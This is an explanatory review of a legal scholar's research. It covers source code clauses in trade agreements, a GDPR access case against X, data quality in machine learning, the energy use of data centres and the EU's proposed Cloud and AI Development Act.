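In October 2023 the United States, the most powerful sponsor of source code clauses, withdrew its support for them, citing the policy space it needed to regulate AI and other digital technologies. Irion had made essentially the same argument. The withdrawal changed the WTO talks on electronic commerce, where she had seen the greatest danger in her 2021 study. The EU had proposed a source code clause there. Its bilateral clauses cover software from partners such as Japan and the UK, but a WTO clause with American participation would have covered American software too. The text that emerged in 2024 has no source code clause. This outcome matches Irion's preferred option, but the American reversal explains it better than her study does.

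The UK kept the clause in its agreements. In an Oxford policy brief, eight experts, including Irion and Sanchez-Graells, urged it to reconsider. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) favours removing the clause and adapting existing rules on trade secrets, with an explicit exclusion for regulation of AI. If the UK insists on a clause, the paper recommends defining source code narrowly, stating that APIs fall outside it, and providing for audits by companies, consumers, workers and researchers. It also suggests a broad exemption for regulation, modelled on the one the EU uses for privacy.

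The brief makes a more cautious claim about APIs than Irion's earlier work, arguing only that a panel could reasonably count them as source code. It also notes that auditors of large AI models may now need weights and other internal data as well as code. Computer scientists have no settled definition of source code, so it is unclear how much of this material the clause covers.

On procurement, the brief lists limits that Sanchez-Graells had not discussed at length two years earlier. Private contractors perform many public functions, and the AI may come from a supplier several steps removed from the government's contract. Some agreements exempt only "freely negotiated" contracts, but public buyers often impose their terms.

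The group's claim that the clause does little against forced transfer is weaker. Jones and colleagues argue that the governments that force transfers have not signed such clauses. That may be true so far, but supporters want the clause in place before those governments join.

The same experts, who wanted the clause removed, gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. The trade minister, Douglas Alexander, told the inquiry that the UK's exceptions left enough room for future AI regulation. In December 2024 the inquiry's report, *Data and digital trade*, called the evidence "mixed" and recommended a comprehensive review of source code provisions, particularly the exceptions, rather than removal of the clause.

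The EU has continued to use the clause, including in its agreement with Singapore. In *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings*, EDRi objects that the exceptions in that agreement must still pass trade-law tests of proportionality. The newer agreement with India meets more of Irion's concerns. The two sides plan to sign it on 16 December 2026, according to the Times of Oman's *India-EU FTA 'ready' for Dec 16 signing during PM Modi's Brussels visit* (2026). The European Parliament must then consent, and the agreement is expected to enter into force by mid-2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-EU FTA Expected to Be Signed in Dec* (2026).

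Article 9.9 of the published text starts with the usual ban. It then preserves the right of regulators, courts and conformity assessment bodies to require source code for inspections, investigations and similar purposes, in order to enforce laws with legitimate aims. A footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among those aims. This exception also covers private assessors if a public authority has delegated powers to them.

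Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, argues that these exceptions apply only once a case is under way, leaving India unable to audit credit-scoring and medical systems in advance. The agreement's text does not support this well, because it lets authorities require source code as a condition for import, sale or use, and conformity assessments often take place before a product reaches the market. Kushe is right that the India–UK agreement mentions algorithmic accountability by name, while the India–EU agreement does not.

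Under the India text, an assessor with delegated powers could demand the source code of a European credit-scoring system before an Indian lender used it. A university or consumer group without such powers could not rely on the exception. The text also does not define source code or make clear whether the term includes APIs.

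## What is she working on now?

In January 2026 Irion started her current project, "Artificial secrecy", with a grant from NWO, the Dutch research council. She and her team are studying how EU digital law balances the protection of confidential information against transparency. A main concern of the project is journalists, consumer groups and academics, whom the exceptions in source code clauses mostly leave out. IViR's *Artificial secrecy* points out that nobody can detect unlawful discrimination or deceptive practices online without some evidence, or at least information to act on.

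Irion leads the project. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou is its postdoctoral researcher, and Vilma Margarit Nikolaeva is writing a doctorate on technology companies' "blanket trade secrecy claims", according to IViR. The grant funds research that scholars propose out of curiosity. IViR's announcements list no publications from the project yet. Irion's most detailed recent work on the subject is an expert opinion she co-wrote for a court case shortly before the project began.

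### Trade secrets and the right of access

In October 2023 X, formerly Twitter, restricted Danny Mekić's account after he posted a message. X did not tell him, and he found out through others. He asked X for his data under Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to access the personal data an organisation holds about them. X's answer did not satisfy him, so he sued. The court ordered X to hand over more, including its notes on him from Guano, its internal moderation system. X blacked out large parts of the notes, citing trade secrets, and appealed.

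Irion and her IViR colleagues Paddy Leerssen and Ljubiša Metikoš wrote the opinion for the appeal without payment. It dates from November 2025, and IViR listed it in January 2026. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (roughly, "The right of access under Article 15 GDPR and the appeal to legitimate interests") begins with the scope of the right. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a copy must reproduce the data fully and faithfully. Personal data include other people's assessments of someone, such as a doctor's diagnosis, and the right extends to log files. Mekić could therefore see how X had assessed his posts and his account, and X could not simply black out the dates. He did not have to give a reason for his request.

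Article 15 also gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court held that the explanation must cover how the particular decision was made, in terms a non-expert can understand. X could not just state that an account had at some point broken the rules, because nobody could contest such a vague claim. But the right does not extend to an algorithm's mathematical formula, so it cannot replace the white-box audits that Irion defends in her work on trade.

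A company may withhold data to protect the rights of others, which include its own trade secrets, but only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The right balance depends on the facts of each case, so legislation cannot settle it in advance. A company that fears disclosure can instead give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which will weigh the competing interests. Internal information is a trade secret only if it is secret and commercially valuable for that reason, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

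Irion and her co-authors conclude that a printout from Guano is unlikely to meet this definition. On security, they argue that the notes contain the results of moderation, not the logic behind it, and that Mekić's data would hardly help anyone reconstruct that logic. They also see limited risk in setting a precedent for later requests. This last claim is the most debatable, since people who pooled the notes on many accounts could learn much more than one user can.

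The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2026. According to the *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) of ICTRecht, a Dutch legal consultancy, the judges read the unredacted notes and considered X's reasons section by section. X lost on most points. For example, it could not explain why showing this user the "not suitable for work" labels in his notes would help anyone get round its systems. The labels from its advertising system showed only a level of reliability and did not reveal the underlying logic. This reasoning is close to the opinion's argument about moderation.

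X won on two points. It could leave out employees' names, which Mekić had not wanted anyway, and the exact times of automated actions. Bot operators could exploit exact times, which reveal how fast the system reacts, so the court thought giving the day was enough. ICTRecht does not mention the expert opinion, and the judges may have reached similar conclusions without it.

Members of the Tweede Kamer (2026), the Dutch lower house, called the ruling historic in written questions to the government and asked whether every user now had a right to nearly complete access. That may be too optimistic, since X lost largely because its reasons were too general, and a company with better documentation might withhold more. Even complete access would show Mekić only his own data. A researcher needs data on many people to find out whether a platform treats one group of users worse than another, and Article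 15 gives no direct right to such data.

### Data quality in machine learning

Irion has also worked with computer scientists on how engineers put EU rules into practice. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the AI Act requires the training data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative. Engineers would check for errors and gaps anyway, because poor data make poor models, but Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) note in *Detective Work We Shouldn’t Have to Do* that the legal requirements also extend to accountability, risk management and human rights. For example, a team building a credit-scoring system whose predictions are accurate overall might still have to establish where its data came from and whether some applicants are under-represented.

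Irion wrote the study with Yichun Wang, Paul Groth and Hazar Harmouch, all of the University of Amsterdam, and IViR listed it in June 2026. They held semi-structured interviews with people in the EU who work on machine learning in regulated settings. The study's title is apparently a participant's phrase, and it suggests frustration with avoidable work.

*Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026), by the same four authors, matches established measures of data quality to specific EU requirements and then reports an online survey of more than 180 data practitioners in the EU. The survey is a better guide than interviews to how common a given problem is, though interviews are good for finding out why compliance is hard.

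### Data centres

Irion's early cloud research dealt with the records that people store on a company's servers, and since 2025 she has also written about data centres. The EU wants these to be "highly energy efficient and sustainable" by 2030. In their post *Towards planet-proof computing*, Commins and Irion (2025) doubt that current policy will achieve this, because it makes data centres more efficient without limiting their growth. The post condenses a longer journal article that Irion wrote with Jessica Commins, a junior lecturer at Amsterdam.

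The industry's usual measure of efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total power of the facility / power of its IT equipment

The average PUE is about 1.56, so for every megawatt-hour that goes into computing, a data centre uses another 0.56, mostly for cooling. If an operator cut its PUE from 1.56 to 1.2 but doubled its computing, it would look more efficient but use about 54% more electricity. Efficiency can encourage such growth, which economists call the rebound effect. The Commission stated in 2023 that growing cloud use had so far offset the efficiency gains.

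Commins and Irion make ten proposals to the EU:

1. Update the forecasts of electricity use. The Commission's worst case was 160 terawatt-hours by 2030, but the International Energy Agency expected 150 as early as 2026.
2. Make the 2030 goal legally binding, and manage the sector's growth and carbon footprint.
3. Consider what data centres' demand for renewable energy does to other sectors. In Ireland, it has grown by more than all the wind energy added since 2017.
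4. Do not endorse small nuclear reactors without scientific assessments.
5. Reduce waste heat first, and reuse only what is unavoidable.
6. Publish detailed data as well as national and regional totals.
7. Make operators report local energy and water use separately from any offsets.
8. Back up the reporting duties with economic incentives and binding requirements for sustainable investment.
9. Look at the efficiency of software, and at "dark data", which organisations store but never use.
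10. Assess whether AI and other heavy uses of computing are worth their environmental cost.

The seventh would be fairly easy to adopt and would make a real difference. Operators can currently buy renewable energy certificates from anywhere in Europe and attribute them to any site, which can hide the emissions of a particular data centre. The tenth is the most ambitious and the least developed. Commins and Irion call for a "proportionality framework" but do not explain who would decide whether a use of AI is worth its electricity, or how.

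### The Cloud and AI Development Act

Commins and Irion expected these questions to come up again in the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), a regulation the Commission was then preparing. Irion responded to the consultation in July 2025 with *Public consultation on the legislative proposal*. The Commission published its proposal on 3 June 2026, and the Parliament and the Council of member states now have to agree on a text.

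The European Commission cites dependence on non-EU cloud companies as a main reason for the Act. Three of them control over 70% of the European cloud market. Foreign laws can require them to hand over data, and decisions made abroad could interrupt their services.

A 2026 Dutch case, also described by ICTRecht, illustrates both risks. The Dutch company Solvinity manages the platform behind DigiD, the login for government services. When the American company Kyndryl planned to buy it, three citizens sued to end the state's contract with Solvinity, because American law can require US companies to hand over data even from European servers. The judge let the state extend the contract, mainly because switching suppliers responsibly would take six to eight months and ending the contract would disrupt public services. The government then provisionally prohibited the takeover.

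CADA has two main parts. The first would expand data centre capacity, which the EU wants to triple, by simplifying permits, limiting the procedure to 12 months and creating special zones where permits come faster. The second would set up four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. Public bodies would assess the risk of their activities and buy services at the corresponding level. Level 1 covers basic security and sovereignty and allows foreign ownership (Euronews, 2026). Higher levels require more, and level 3 generally excludes providers controlled by a non-EU country.

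Irion co-wrote two critiques in November 2026. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026), written with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, analyses the Act's rules on sovereignty and public purchasing. A position paper by Vogiatzoglou, Irion, Anushka Mittal, Laurens Naudts and Charis Papaevangelou covers the Act more broadly, and the University of Amsterdam summarises it in *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026). Both groups agree with the Commission that the dependence is a serious problem, but object that the Act would do too little about it.

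Their main objection concerns level 1. The higher levels are for activities that contribute to "the preservation of public order", and Warso and Irion estimate that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1. Those activities would not go through the risk assessment that could justify stricter requirements, so a town that wanted a European provider for its library system, for example, would probably have no grounds to insist on one. The levels could thus limit what public bodies may require instead of setting a minimum standard. Irion warns that the proposal could "even prevent public sector organisations from consciously choosing a European alternative".

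The higher levels have gaps too. Level 2 allows "sovereign cloud" services involving the big American companies. Level 3 makes an exception for "associated third countries", which the Commission could recognise after the Act becomes law. The Commission estimates that only 10% of uses would need the levels that exclude foreign providers. The Act also excludes hardware from the sovereignty assessment and does not expressly stop providers from training AI on customers' data within the EU.

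Warso and Irion would drop the public order threshold, or at least define it broadly. They want public bodies to use several providers by default and prefer open source software, and they would ban AI training on a public body's data without its explicit authorisation. Two of their proposals resemble Irion's earlier work. They want the Commission to publish its reasons when it gives a country special status, which she also called for in her 2016 study of data transfers. They also want independent authorities to oversee the system, as with media regulators, because the Commission is exposed to geopolitical pressure.

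The position paper questions why data centres should take priority over other users of energy, water, land and grid capacity. Its five authors want clear sustainability rules and a say for local communities, and they point out that extra capacity may simply go to foreign companies. Their position is in some tension with replacing American providers, because European providers will need data centres too. Euronews has nearly the opposite worry, that heavy compliance burdens will make the 12-month limit on permits meaningless.

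Industry is divided. In *Cloud AI Development Act*, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomes the proposal as an important step for Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. It wants the levels to reflect how sensitive each use is, and the system to stay open to "trusted partners". CCIA's European office (2026) supports the expansion of data centres but calls the Act "a direct recipe for fragmented discrimination across Europe in 27 different ways". It fears that national governments will shut out foreign providers, and that the rules could spread to banks and energy companies.

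CCIA thinks the Act gives governments too much freedom to exclude American companies, while Irion and her co-authors think it gives them too little. The Commission's 10% estimate supports the second view, but much depends on how governments interpret "public order". The broad definition that Warso and Irion want would make the exclusions CCIA fears more likely.

It could also create a problem in trade law. The WTO's procurement agreement, which binds both the EU and the United States, generally forbids discrimination against foreign suppliers in the contracts it covers, but allows measures necessary to protect public order. The Commission may have chosen its threshold with that exception in mind. If the EU dropped the threshold, it could favour European providers more freely but might find the preference harder to defend in a trade dispute.
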